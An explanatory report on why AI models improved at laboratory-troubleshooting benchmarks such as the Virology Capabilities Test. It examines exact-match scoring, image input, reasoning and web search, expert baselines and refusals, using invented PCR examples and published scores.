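# Why AI models got better at troubleshooting laboratory experiments: image input, reasoning and web search

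## What troubleshooting tests ask, and how a cause of the gains could be isolated

Wet-lab troubleshooting means finding out why an experiment with liquids, cells or chemicals failed and what to change before the next attempt. Biologists usually take such problems to a more experienced colleague, but general-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT, can now answer many of the same questions. One measure of this ability is the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), a set of practical problems about laboratory work with viruses. In 2025, OpenAI's model o3 answered 43.8% of the test's questions correctly, while expert virologists averaged 22.1%, according to the Center for AI Safety's *An Expert Virology Benchmark*.

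Models of that generation differed from earlier ones in several ways at once. They could read images, search the web and reason at length before answering, and their developers had trained them on newer data. A test score does not show which of these differences produced the gains, but anyone who wants to predict the next model's score, or to judge a model without image input, needs to know.

### Protocols, and why experiments fail

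A laboratory protocol lists the materials, amounts, temperatures and times for an experiment, and the order of the steps. *LabCompiler* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that turns protocols into instructions for people and laboratory machines, and sorts protocol defects into four kinds. A value can be wrong, such as an incubation at 4°C that should run at 37°C. A step can be missing. Two distant steps can disagree, as when one calls for a certain number of samples and the other gives reagents for a different number. Or an instruction can be too vague to follow, like "an appropriate amount of buffer" where the original had 500 microlitres. Li and colleagues inserted such defects into sound protocols to make 2,000 test cases, and also collected natural errors from protocols by teams in iGEM, a synthetic biology competition.

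A good protocol can still fail because reagents degrade, pipettes drift out of calibration, or people skip a tube. Every protocol also leaves things out, so two operators may carry out the same text differently, as Li and colleagues point out. Operators fill the gaps largely with tacit knowledge, which people gain at the bench and seldom write down, such as what healthy cells look like after two divisions, or which steps marked "optional" are in fact necessary. Some of this knowledge does get recorded when scientists adapt published protocols for their own use. *BenchBench-Protocol* (2026) compared adapted versions with the originals and turned the differences into 149 test tasks.

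### A question in two forms

Troubleshooting questions follow a fairly standard format. For *LABBench2*, a large test of biology research skills, Laurent, Bou and colleagues (2026) had experts take a protocol and introduce an error that would unmistakably spoil the result. The experts then described the spoiled result and asked which error would cause it. The prompt limits the answer to one error, because models otherwise tend to give several.

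Here is an invented select-all-that-apply question. A student uses PCR (polymerase chain reaction), a routine method for making millions of copies of a chosen piece of DNA, to copy a 400-letter stretch of DNA from six tomato leaves. The student then runs the products through a gel, which separates DNA by length into bands. All six leaf samples give a band at 400 letters, and so does a control tube that had water instead of leaf DNA. Which statements are true?

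- A. Stray DNA probably got into the water, another shared ingredient or the tubes.
- B. The six leaf results do not yet show that the leaves contain the sequence.
- C. Repeating the run with fresh water would help to find the source of the problem.
- D. The machine failed to heat the tubes.
- E. Using more leaf DNA would remove the band from the control.

A, B and C are true. D cannot be right because the copying clearly worked, and E would have no effect in a tube with no leaf DNA.

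The image version of the question replaces the two sentences about the bands with a photograph of the gel. The reader has to find the control lane, see whether it holds a band, and judge how far down the band sits. A faint smudge near the bottom is usually short starter pieces of DNA sticking to each other, which is common and mostly harmless. A band level with those in the sample lanes means contamination. But someone who never saw the photograph might still pick A, because questions about a control tube are so often about contamination. Another version attaches the photograph but keeps the two sentences, so it can be answered without looking at the photograph. Both versions count as image questions here, because the term covers any question that comes with a picture, whether or not the picture is needed.

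Reading an image and knowing what to do about it are separate skills. *LabOPBench* (2026), a set of 756 questions about laboratory decisions, includes a case from thin-layer chromatography, where a solvent carries spots of a mixture up a coated plate. Experts saw that the spots were properly placed and blamed the solvent. The model misread the image, judging the spots badly placed, and blamed overloading. In another case, better image reading would not have helped. The task was to sample a mixture of solid and liquid for chemical analysis, and the model proposed filtering it and analysing only the clear liquid, which would have left out the solid that the chemist also wanted to measure.

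### The Virology Capabilities Test

SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, built the VCT with funding through an industry-backed programme described in the Frontier Model Forum's *Grant-Making to Address AI-Bio Risk Challenges*. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* lists the VCT among the three most commonly used publicly described biology benchmarks. It covers laboratory methods and troubleshooting, and excludes general molecular biology and material its makers judged too hazardous.

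SecureBio's *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance* gives the fullest account of how the questions were developed. Virologists submitted more than 500 questions drawn from their own laboratory experience. Other experts reviewed and edited each one without knowing who wrote it. Non-experts then tried the questions using web search, and SecureBio removed those they could answer. Of the 322 that remained, 221 include an image and the other 101 make up the text-only subset. Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025), in *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills*, add that many questions came from niche problems the contributors had run into themselves. According to the Frontier Model Forum, the images are original micrographs and photographs, so a search is unlikely to find the same image with an explanation.

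All this was meant to make the test "Google-proof", as its makers put it. The filter removed questions that a non-expert could answer by searching, but an AI model with a search tool might still find useful information, because it can read far more pages and interpret the jargon.

The test has also changed. The July 2026 release has 279 questions, 107 text-only and 172 that require an image, according to Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). The text-only group grew by six while the total fell by 43, so the revision did more than delete questions, and scores on the two versions are not strictly comparable.

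### What exact-match scoring does to a score

A VCT question in its usual format presents between four and ten statements, and the model must select all the true ones. In the 2026 release Reflection AI applied exact-match scoring, under which a question counts as right only if the model selects every true statement and no false one. Write $T_q$ for the set of true statements in question $q$, and $M_q$ for the set that the model selects. On a test of $N$ questions the score is then

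$$\text{score} = \frac{\text{number of questions with } M_q = T_q}{N}$$

A question adds one to the count only if the two sets match exactly. In the tomato example, a model that picks A and B but misses C scores zero, even though it judged four of the five statements correctly.

Random guessing therefore rarely succeeds. With $n$ statements there are $2^n$ possible selections, so a random selection is correct about 6% of the time with four statements and 0.1% of the time with ten. The rule also widens score differences between test-takers who do much better than guessing. If a model judges each statement correctly with probability $p$, independently of the others, it gets the whole question right with probability $p^n$.

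| Accuracy per statement | 4 statements | 5 statements | 10 statements |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (coin toss) | 6% | 3% | 0.1% |
| 74% | 30% | 22% | 5% |
| 85% | 52% | 44% | 20% |
| 95% | 81% | 77% | 60% |

In the five-statement column, raising accuracy per statement from 74% to 85% doubles the score, from 22% to 44%. These are very nearly the scores of the virologists and o3, respectively. On this arithmetic, o3 judged 11 more statements in every hundred correctly than the virologists did, which is a real advantage but doesn't mean it knew twice as much.

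The independence assumption is not quite true. Kanzow, Schmidt and colleagues (2023), in *Use of Multiple-Select Multiple-Choice Items in a Dental Undergraduate Curriculum*, rescored the same student answers under dozens of rules. On questions with five or six true-or-false statements, the average score fell from 0.86 with partial credit for each statement to 0.51 under all-or-nothing scoring, a very large drop caused by the scoring rule alone. If errors were independent, the all-or-nothing average would have been between 0.41 and 0.47. Errors evidently cluster, since a student who does not know the topic gets several statements wrong at once, so the formula slightly underestimates all-or-nothing scores.

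AI models show the same thing. *SATA-BENCH* (Xu, Cui and colleagues, 2025) gave 27 models select-all-that-apply questions from fields such as law, news and biomedicine. The model o3 selected 81.2% of the correct options, and 87.5% of the options it selected were correct, but its exact-match score was 41.8%. Most models selected too few options. When the researchers told three models how many answers were correct, the average exact-match score rose from 33% to 54%, while the share of selected options that were correct barely changed. So a model can gain about 20 points on a test like this by getting better at judging how many options to select.

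Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) showed more generally, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, that many sudden leaps in ability become smooth improvement when researchers replace an all-or-nothing measure with a gradual one. They apply the same $p^n$ to the words or digits of an answer, and also concede that independence is only an approximation. Scoring does not explain every jump, however. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025), models trained on addition still fell into distinct clusters under a continuous measure. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) recommends using a continuous score where possible before claiming that an ability has appeared, which seems right. For the VCT, that would mean publishing accuracy per statement alongside the exact-match figure.

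### Four explanations

Scoring can exaggerate a gain but cannot create one, so the models did get better at judging statements. There are four main possible causes.

If better image reading caused the gains, they should appear mostly on questions with images. Removing the images should lower newer models' scores a lot and older models' scores only a little, and scores on the text-only subset should have stayed roughly flat.

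Browsing means letting the model search and read the web while it answers. If browsing caused the gains, they should vanish when testers switch it off, and they should be largest on questions that require an obscure fact available online. The VCT's filter is evidence against this explanation but doesn't rule it out. *AIs are expert level at many virology skills* provides similar evidence, reporting that the virologists averaged 22.1% even though they had internet access.

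Developers train reasoning models to write out a long chain of thought before answering, using reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts. Many of these models have a reasoning effort setting that controls how much thinking they do. If reasoning explains the gains, the same model should score higher with more effort, especially on questions where it has to eliminate causes one by one, as with statement D in the tomato example. Scores should also have jumped when reasoning models arrived in the autumn of 2024.

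The remaining possible cause is knowledge from training. Models are trained on many papers, manuals and forum posts, and know-how that seems tacit to any one scientist may be scattered across them. If this explains the gains, they should also appear in models without browsing or a long chain of thought, on questions without images. SecureBio favours this explanation because some models outscored the median expert before reasoning models existed. It suggests that these models reproduce the consensus of a whole field, which is also what the answer key records. This is a plausible reading of the timing, but SecureBio inferred it from scores without varying anything in the models.

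Contamination is a variant of the knowledge explanation in which test questions or answers are in the training data or can be found online. It would produce the same pattern of scores without the troubleshooting skill.

The gains could have more than one cause. A model may need image input to read the gel, knowledge of what a band in the control means, and enough reasoning to apply that knowledge to all five statements.

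### Why comparing models does not settle it

Comparing the overall scores of an old model and a new one cannot show how much image input, reasoning and web search each contributed to the gain, because a new release can change all three at once. When OpenAI (2025) released o3 and the smaller o4-mini, it described them as combining advanced reasoning with web browsing, image analysis and other tools. These abilities also interact. The models can crop an image or search the web in the middle of a chain of thought, so part of what looks like better vision may be reasoning about where to look. Releases also differ in other ways, such as how often the model refuses to answer, and exact-match scoring counts a refusal as an error.

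A subset comparison, which compares scores on one group of questions with scores on another, typically those with images and those without, does somewhat better. If a model gained 20 points on text-only questions, image reading cannot explain all of its improvement. But the groups also cover different topics and may differ in difficulty. An expert baseline, the score of human specialists on the same or comparable questions, helps to check whether one group is harder for people, though what is hard for people may not be hard for models. Small groups also make chance differences larger. With 107 questions in one group and 172 in the other, and scores around 40%, chance alone could produce a gap of up to about 12 points.

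An ablation, which runs the same model on the same questions with one ingredient removed, is stronger evidence. Topic and difficulty stay the same, so they cannot explain the difference in results. Xu and colleagues used this structure when they told models the number of correct answers, except that they added information instead of removing it. LABBench2 comes close to an ablation of image input. Laurent and colleagues ask about each figure in three ways: they give the model the figure alone, give it the whole paper, or leave it to find the paper. They also run models with and without tools.

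### The on/off experiment

The cleanest design tests one model on one set of questions, with images, reasoning and browsing turned on or off in all eight combinations. The effect of each feature is the score with it minus the score without it, with the other two unchanged.

Running all eight combinations matters because the effect of one switch can depend on how the others are set. The invented scores below illustrate this for images and reasoning, with browsing off throughout.

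| | Image off | Image on | Effect of the image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning off | 20% | 25% | 5 points |
| Reasoning on | 35% | 50% | 15 points |

The image adds 5 points without reasoning and 15 points with it. When the effect of one ingredient changes with the presence of another, the two have an interaction, and its size is the difference between the two effects:

$$(50 - 35) - (25 - 20) = 10 \text{ points}$$

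The photograph helps the model somewhat when it answers without reasoning, and considerably more when it can reason about the image.

The share of the gain credited to images therefore depends on the order in which image input and reasoning are added. Of the 30 points gained from both, image input gets credit for 5 if it is added first and 15 if it is added after reasoning, and reasoning gets the rest. Both divisions are valid, because 10 of the points appear only when the two are used together. A researcher who ran only one ablation, such as removing the image from the full model, would report 15 points for images and not learn that the figure depended on reasoning.

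Exact-match scoring again distorts the comparison, because it stretches differences more at the higher end of the scale. If every question had five independent statements, the four invented scores would correspond to 72%, 76%, 81% and 87% of statements judged correctly. By that measure, the image adds about 3 points without reasoning and 6 with it. The interaction shrinks from 10 points to about 3, so much of it was an effect of the scoring rule.

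Even the full set of eight runs on a new model explains only that model's score, not its gain over an older one. If images added 15 points to both models' scores, they would explain none of the gain. Image reading accounts for progress only if its effect has grown. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that an old model scored 18% without images and 20% with them, while a new one scored 35% and 50%. The gain is 30 points with images and 17 without them, so the other 13 points come from the new model's better use of images. Comparing old and new models is therefore useful after all, provided that both are tested with the same features switched on and off.

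Reasoning is harder to isolate than image input or web search. A tester can turn down a model's reasoning effort, but the model keeps what it learned from reinforcement learning. Comparing effort settings therefore measures the benefit of more thinking time, not the benefit of that training.

Knowledge from training cannot be switched off. To isolate its effect, a developer would have to train the same model twice, once without the relevant literature, which costs vastly more than rerunning a test. In practice, researchers infer it from the score that remains when images, reasoning and browsing are all off, and from how that score grows from one model to the next. Contamination, fewer refusals and improvement at ticking the right number of boxes can also raise this score, so it is better to treat it as a rough estimate of knowledge, and probably an overestimate.

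## How models compare with human experts, and when they passed them

Knowing when models passed human experts can help explain why they improved. If models overtook specialists on written questions before reasoning models existed, they did so without that kind of reasoning. Poor image reading may have been the obstacle if they took a year longer to overtake specialists on photographs. Several organisations have published results that help date these changes, but the answers range from early 2024 to "not yet", depending on who took which test.

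### The virology result of 2025

o3 scored 43.8% on the VCT, while virologists averaged 22.1%. *AIs are expert level at many virology skills* reports that the virologists answered questions in their own sub-areas, so unfamiliar subject matter does not explain their low average. When the test's makers compared o3 with each virologist on questions from that person's speciality, o3 did better than 94% of them. The Center for AI Safety reported that all but one of the leading models beat the expert average.

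OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) later reported that there were 36 of these experts and that the score at the 78th percentile was 30.8%, which is 13 points below o3's. If the 94% refers to the same panel, only two of the experts matched or beat o3. Assuming again that each question has five independent statements, the virologist at the 78th percentile judged about 79% of statements correctly, roughly midway between the average member of the panel and o3.

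Models have also matched or passed experts on other biology tests. Justen (2025), in *LLMs outperform experts on challenging biology benchmarks*, ran 27 models on eight sets of questions, ten times each, and found several models at or above expert level on sets other than the VCT, including one about planning DNA cloning. Epoch AI found that models mostly scored below the expert baselines on such tests in early 2023 but later rose clearly above them, with scores close to 100% on most. On the VCT, by contrast, o3 passed the experts but still got more than half the questions wrong.

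### OpenAI's tests in August 2025

In August 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, two text-only models that anyone can download. The *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) gives results for these two models, o3 and several others on four troubleshooting tests, each with its own human comparison.

| Test | Form of answer | Questions | Human scores | Models in August 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
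| Virology troubleshooting | Multiple choice | 350 | Average 40% | All above |
| Tacit knowledge and troubleshooting | Multiple choice | 60 | 80th percentile 63%, consensus 80% | All above the first, none above the second |
| ProtocolQA, open-ended | Short written answer | 108 | Median 42%, consensus 54% | All below both |
| TroubleshootingBench | Short written answer | 156 | 80th percentile 36.4% | All below |

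A consensus score grades the panel's most common answer to each question. It is usually higher than the typical member's score, because individual mistakes cancel out.

The ProtocolQA questions, like those in LABBench2, describe an experiment that went wrong because of a planted error and ask how to fix the procedure. In ProtocolQA, the error is a major one inserted into a published protocol. OpenAI turned 108 of ProtocolQA's multiple-choice questions into open-ended ones and gave them to 19 scientists with PhDs and more than a year of laboratory experience.

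OpenAI designed TroubleshootingBench, a new benchmark, so that no model could have been trained on its questions or could find them online. Scientists with PhDs wrote down protocols they had used themselves, and were asked to change at least several steps in any protocol that came from a publication. For each of 52 protocols, the scientist then wrote three questions that introduced a realistic mistake, such as breaking up a sample badly, and described the failed result. Twelve other scientists with PhDs provided the human scores.

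So models were ahead of the average person on multiple-choice virology questions and behind good specialists on both written tests. The multiple-choice format lets people and models recognise a cause instead of having to think of one, as when statement A in the tomato example mentions stray DNA. This explains the difference only if it helps models more than it helps people. The comparisons also used different thresholds. On TroubleshootingBench the models had to beat the 80th percentile, so a model could have outscored the average member of that panel and still failed. OpenAI reports no average for the panel.

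The gpt-oss models also scored above the human average of 40% on the virology questions, some of which include pictures. These models cannot take image input, so image reading does not explain why they beat the average.

The 40% is hard to reconcile with the VCT's 22.1%. SecureBio supplied both question sets, both cover virology troubleshooting, and they are similar in size, at 350 and 322 questions. OpenAI gave no details of the people who scored 40% and no reason for the gap. In July 2026 it still described a set of 350 questions, but it had replaced the 40% with the 36 virologists' 22.1% and gave a threshold of 31%. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra, from September 2026, gives the number of questions as 322. OpenAI doesn't explain the changes in any of these cards.

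The 40% might come from a more generous scoring rule, since partial credit can raise an average by far more than 18 points, as the dental students' results showed. It might also come from an older set of questions, since outside reviewers had prompted OpenAI to replace an out-of-date virology test shortly before it published the gpt-oss card. The discrepancy hardly matters for o3, which scored above both baselines, but a model that scored 35% would be better than an expert by one baseline and worse by the other.

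### The UK Institute's dated record

The best dates for when models passed human experts come from the *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025 by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body (UK government, *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet*, 2025). The report draws on tests of more than 30 systems since November 2023 and covers models released up to October 2025. It does not name the models in its laboratory results.

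| When | What models did for the first time | Expert scores |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2024 | Beat biology PhDs on open-ended biology questions | 38% |
| Mid-2024 | Beat experts at written troubleshooting | 44% in biology, 38% in chemistry |
| Late 2024 | Wrote feasible protocols | – |
| Mid-2025 | Beat experts at troubleshooting from images | 42%, 48% and 64% on three kinds of question |

The written troubleshooting questions are open-ended and cover common problems, from setting up an experiment to checking whether it worked. By late 2025, every frontier model that the UK AI Security Institute tested outscored the experts, and the best scored almost 90% higher. The biology experts averaged 44%, so the best model scored a little above 80%.

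The Institute wrote the image questions as messages a beginner might send with a picture attached, asking, for example, which colonies on a dish are the right ones, whether a culture is contaminated, or what an instrument reading means. It ran each question 20 times per model. Until shortly before mid-2025, the models' answers were far worse than the advice a PhD student in a relevant laboratory could give.

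### What the order of events suggests

OpenAI released o1-preview, the first reasoning model open to the public, in September 2024. The leading models in the middle of that year, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, were not reasoning models. Models therefore seem to have passed the Institute's experts on written troubleshooting by using knowledge from training, plus any step-by-step working that older models produce when prompted for it.

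The date is imprecise. "Mid-2024" is only a few months before o1-preview's release in September, and the UK government notes that the Institute tests some systems before their release, so an early version of a reasoning model could in principle have been the first to pass the experts. This is less likely because models had already beaten biology PhDs on the Institute's wider set of questions at the beginning of 2024, about eight months before o1-preview, and the troubleshooting questions are a subset of its biology and chemistry questions.

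Models also kept improving after they passed the experts. A model needed to score just over 44% to pass them in biology, and the best model of late 2025 scored nearly 40 points more than that. Most of that rise happened while reasoning models were replacing older, non-reasoning ones. The dates are therefore evidence against reasoning being what got models past the experts, but reasoning could still explain much of the lead that followed.

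The point at which models passed experts at troubleshooting from images is harder to interpret. ChatGPT has accepted images since the autumn of 2023, but for well over a year models still gave worse advice than a specialist when shown a photograph of a culture dish, so image input alone was evidently not enough. By mid-2025, models had become better at reading images and had also learned to reason at length, and o3 could do both together. The UK AI Security Institute credits a combination of vision, knowledge and reasoning, but has not separated their effects.

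Part of the year between models passing experts on written questions and passing them on image questions may be due to differences in the experts' scores. A model that scored 45% on every test, with or without images, would pass both written baselines (44% and 38%) but only one of the three image baselines, because the other two are 48% and 64%. It would look weak at images only because the Institute's experts did well on those questions. The date when models pass experts depends on both scores, and the expert score is a single measurement of a particular panel.

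The Institute's record suggests that models passed experts on text before images, but OpenAI's results show the reverse. In August 2025 models were ahead of experts on the virology set, which includes pictures, but behind on ProtocolQA and TroubleshootingBench, which consist of written protocols and written descriptions of what went wrong. OpenAI's results suggest that models passed experts on multiple-choice questions before those requiring written answers. However, the answer format doesn't fully explain the results, because the Institute's troubleshooting questions are also open-ended, and models passed its experts on those a year before o3 failed to pass OpenAI's experts.

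The tests differ in too many ways to tell which difference matters. The Institute compared models with an expert score of 44%, apparently an average, while OpenAI used the top fifth of a panel or the panel's consensus. The Institute's questions cover common problems, whereas TroubleshootingBench focuses on know-how that its writers thought was unpublished.

SecureBio's results support the Institute's conclusion. SecureBio tested GPT-5.5 in April 2026, and it was the first OpenAI model to outscore every expert who had taken the VCT. Earlier OpenAI models had already outscored all the experts on three text-only tests. One of these, the Molecular Biology Capabilities Test, follows the design of the VCT but covers routine methods such as western blotting, a way of detecting a particular protein in a sample. If images had held models back on the VCT, we would expect them to pass the experts on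 text-only tests first, as they did. But the text-only tests have different questions and experts, so this is again a subset comparison at best.

### Where the models of 2026 stand

Models have kept improving on the VCT, but more slowly. The top OpenAI score rose from 43.8% for o3 in April 2025 to 52.0% for GPT-5.5 a year later, and to about 54% for GPT-5.6 Sol in mid-2026, according to SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*. GPT-6 Astra then scored 57.8% in SecureBio's tests, excluding questions it refused to answer. OpenAI published that result in September 2026. Astra scored 57.7% on a revised version of the test.

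If we again assume five statements per question, the rise from 43.8% to 57.8% means that accuracy per statement rose from about 85% for o3 to about 90% for Astra.

SecureBio reported that GPT-5.5 was the second model, after Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, to outscore every expert on the VCT. GPT-5.6 Sol outscored every expert on all four of SecureBio's knowledge tests. The VCT has also become a common benchmark outside OpenAI. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 lists it among the biological evaluations.

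Newer models refuse more questions on these topics, which makes their scores harder to compare. OpenAI reports Astra's results twice, once with refusals counted as wrong and once with refusals counted as right. The first figure understates what the model knows, and the second is an upper bound. From these two one can work out a third, the score on the questions that Astra did answer. If $s$ is the score with refusals wrong and $s^{+}$ the score with refusals right, the share of refusals is $s^{+} - s$, and the score among answered questions is

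$$\frac{s}{1 - (s^{+} - s)}$$

For the virology set, this gives $0.558 / (1 - 0.073)$, or about 60%.

| GPT-6 Astra | Refusals wrong | Refusals left out (calculated) | Refusals right | Expert threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 55.8% | 60% | 63.1% | 31% |
| Tacit knowledge and troubleshooting | 63.3% | 86% | 90.0% | 80% |
| ProtocolQA, open-ended | 41.4% | 43% | 45.4% | 54% |
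| TroubleshootingBench | 48.4% | 57% | 63.5% | 36.4% |

The tacit-knowledge set is the only test where the way refusals are counted changes whether Astra scores above the experts. Astra declined more than a quarter of the questions in that set. However refusals are counted, it scores above the experts on the virology set and TroubleshootingBench, and below them on ProtocolQA.

Of these tests, TroubleshootingBench is the most informative about causes. In August 2025 every model scored below the strong specialists' 36.4%. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 48.0% in July 2026, and GPT-5.5 had scored somewhat higher a few months earlier, according to OpenAI. So models passed strong specialists on this test within about a year, and better image reading cannot be the reason, because the questions are written. Models also passed the specialists long after reasoning models arrived, so reasoning is a possible cause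 here, unlike in the Institute's record.

On ProtocolQA, by contrast, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 43.5% and Astra scored slightly less. Sol answered 47 of the 108 questions correctly, compared with 45 for the median expert of 2025 and 58 for the threshold. Because the questions are a sample, the score has a standard error of nearly five percentage points, so Sol was level with the median expert and probably below the threshold.

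Models score lower on ProtocolQA, which uses well-known published protocols that are very likely in the training data, than on TroubleshootingBench, which uses protocols that OpenAI describes as unavailable online. Contamination would produce the opposite pattern. General difficulty does not explain the gap either, because the human thresholds are 54% on ProtocolQA and 36.4% on TroubleshootingBench, so people seem to find the published protocols easier. Having read a protocol may not help much when the task is to guess which of many possible mistakes the question writer planted in it.

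OpenAI now considers TroubleshootingBench close to saturated, meaning that it no longer separates better models from worse ones, and may retire it. Refusals account for some of the saturation, but Astra also missed about two in five of the questions it answered. If scores have stopped rising, many of the remaining questions may have answers that only the people who wrote them would give. This explanation is weaker for ProtocolQA, because experts reached the expected answer 54% of the time, more often than the models do.

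### How much weight the human scores can bear

"Expert level" has meant several things in these comparisons. In August 2025, every model OpenAI tested on the tacit-knowledge set scored above the 80th-percentile expert but below the expert consensus, which was 17 points higher. Whether the models had passed the experts therefore depended on which baseline was used. On ProtocolQA, OpenAI described the same 54% score as the experts' consensus in 2025 and as the 80th-percentile expert's performance in 2026. The two could be equal, but the company has not said that they are.

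The range is just as wide on the VCT. According to SecureBio, some models outscored the median virologist before the autumn of 2024. No OpenAI model outscored the best virologist until the spring of 2026. The Institute's charts compare the best model so far with the experts' score. Comparing the best of about 30 systems with a typical expert always gives an earlier date than comparing it with the best expert.

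The upper thresholds are less reliable when the panel of experts is small. With 12 people, the 80th percentile is about the third- or fourth-best score, so one unusually good or careless participant can move it by several points. SecureBio also notes that experts often answer only some of the questions. On its test of rare specialist knowledge, GPT-5.5 beat every expert except one, who had answered only two questions.

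The experts also don't always troubleshoot experiments for a living. For its biology and chemistry questions, the UK AI Security Institute used PhD holders "or equivalent professionals", and gives four or more years in biosecurity policy as an example. Someone with that background may know a lot about laboratory risks but not how to fix a failed PCR. The number of such people on the panel is not public, but each one would tend to lower the human baseline for troubleshooting, so models would pass it earlier.

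Little is known about how much effort the human experts made. OpenAI describes its panels by number, degree and bench experience, but doesn't report a time limit, payment or any rule about looking things up. A scientist working through a hundred invented failures in an afternoon would probably think less hard about each one than about a failure in their own experiment. By contrast, SecureBio ran GPT-5.5 on every question at least ten times, at a very high reasoning effort. Averaging repeated runs does not inflate a score, but the effort setting can.

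The selection of questions can also widen the gap, even when it is done sensibly. Suppose that experts and a model each answer 60 out of 100 candidate questions correctly, and the test's makers then remove 40 questions that non-experts could answer with a search engine. If the experts had answered all 40 of those correctly and the model only 30, the experts' score falls to 20 out of 60 (33%) and the model's to 30 out of 60 (50%), although they tied on the full set. These numbers are invented, but the VCT used this kind of filter. Its scores are a poor measure of who is better at virology troubleshooting in general, although they fairly compare performance on the hard questions that remain.

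The experts' very low scores raise a further doubt about the VCT, even though it was carefully reviewed and, according to Hendrycks and Hiscott, 57 virologists helped develop it. Exact-match scoring explains much of the low average. Some of the rest may reflect disagreement among experts, since practices differ between laboratories and a statement that is true in one may be doubtful in another. Where experts disagree, the score measures agreement with the answer key, which favours a model that reproduces the field's consensus, as SecureBio suspects these models do.

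Automatic grading affects the written tests more than the multiple-choice ones, where a program only has to check which options were selected. The Institute uses other language models to mark its text troubleshooting questions, and says that checking the quality of these graders is a continuing concern. On HealthBench Professional, a test of medical conversations, OpenAI found that longer answers can earn extra credit and now subtracts points for them, which lowers GPT-5.5's score from 57.2% to 51.8%. If the models wrote much longer answers than the Institute's experts, they may also have gained a few points. That wouldn't explain a lead of nearly 40 points, but it could easily change the date when the first model passed 44%, and the argument about reasoning models depends on that date.

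Test questions are also tidier than laboratory work. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science*, which introduces 100 routine tasks on raw experimental data, criticizes existing image benchmarks because pictures chosen for scientific papers may lack the ambiguity of everyday results. This criticism applies less to the VCT than to most benchmarks because its images are original, but its questions still supply the relevant details and list the possible answers. People at the bench have to decide what to photograph and what to mention. In *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans found from the transcripts of a 2025 trial that the models often gave wrong advice when participants made these choices themselves.

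## Scores on questions that have no image

Models can outscore virologists on the VCT without reading images. About a third of its questions have no image (101 of 322 in the 2025 release and 107 of 279 in the 2026 release). Two developers have published scores on these questions alone, and in both cases the best models beat the experts by a wide margin. It is harder to find out how well models do on the questions with images, but their total scores narrow the range of possible results.

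### Results without images or web search

In November 2026 Reflection AI published test results for its first model, Beam, and 12 others, all open-weight, meaning anyone can download and run them. On the 107 text-only questions, GLM-5.2 scored highest at 56.4%, followed by Inkling 1T at 55.5%. Beam and DeepSeek V4 Pro tied for third at 52%. Experts scored 21.1%.

Reflection AI asked each model every question three times, at the highest reasoning effort and without tools. The models therefore could not search the web, although the virologists in 2025 could. Reflection AI also counted refusals and unfinished answers as wrong, so the scores may slightly understate the models' knowledge.

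Asking each question three times reduces the effect of luck on individual answers, but there are still only 107 questions. A score of 52% therefore has a standard error of nearly five percentage points, so the order of the top few models is uncertain. Beam's lead of 31 points over the experts is far too large to be due to chance.

Reflection AI also ran two SecureBio tests that contain no images, the Molecular Biology Capabilities Test and the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test. The second covers laboratory work with viruses that infect people.

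| Text-only test | Questions | Expert score | Beam | Best of 13 models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VCT, 2026 release | 107 | 21.1% | 52% | 56.4% (GLM-5.2) |
| Molecular biology | 200 | 33% | 48.5% | 59.3% (Kimi K3) |
| Human pathogens | 100 | 31% | 61% | 61% (Beam) |

According to SecureBio, the expert scores on the last two tests are higher than the median expert's. All 13 models scored higher than the expert scores on both tests, and the lowest model scores were 43.2% in molecular biology and 48.3% on human pathogens.

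The models' lead on written questions is unlikely to come from anything they may have learned about gels and cell cultures from pictures during training, because gpt-oss-120b also beat the experts, and OpenAI trained it on text alone. It was one of the 13 models that beat the experts on molecular biology and human pathogens, and it scored 40.7% against the experts' 22.0% on the VCT's original 101 text-only questions, according to Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026).

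Models don't need to read images or search the web to beat experts on these questions, which leaves reasoning and knowledge from training to explain their scores. Scores also seem to be rising without help from images. GLM-5.2 scored 56.4%, about 16 points higher than gpt-oss-120b, which came out in August 2025. The two models answered slightly different sets of about 100 questions each, so the size of that gain is uncertain.

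### How many image questions the models must have got right

A text-only score does not measure how a model would do on the other 172 questions. Beam's score on the full 2026 test would be anywhere from 20%, if it got all of those questions wrong, to 82%, if it got them all right. Reflection AI warns against reading its result as a score on the whole test.

A score on the whole test is more useful because it limits what the image score can be. The model o3 answered 43.8% of the 2025 release correctly, or about 141 of 322 questions. The release had 221 questions with an image and 101 without. Even if o3 answered every text-only question correctly, it must also have answered about 40 of the image questions correctly, or 18%. If it was equally accurate on both kinds, it answered about 97 image questions correctly.

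The same calculation works for any model that has taken the full test. If $F$ is the score on all 322 questions and $T$ the score on the text-only ones, the score on image questions is

$$I = \frac{322F - 101T}{221}$$

SecureBio has also published full scores on this release for the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet (33.6%) and for GPT-5.5 (52.0%). The table shows the image score each model must have had, given an assumed score on the text-only questions.

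| Assumed text-only score | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | o3 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 3% | 18% | 30% |
| 75% | 15% | 30% | 41% |
| 56% | 23% | 38% | 50% |
| Same as the image score | 34% | 44% | 52% |

The first row gives a strict minimum, but it assumes a perfect text-only score, which is not realistic. The third row is closer to a sensible lower estimate because it uses 56%, the best open-weight model's score on the revised text-only questions in late 2026. If o3 scored no higher than that on the text-only questions, it got at least 38% of the image questions right.

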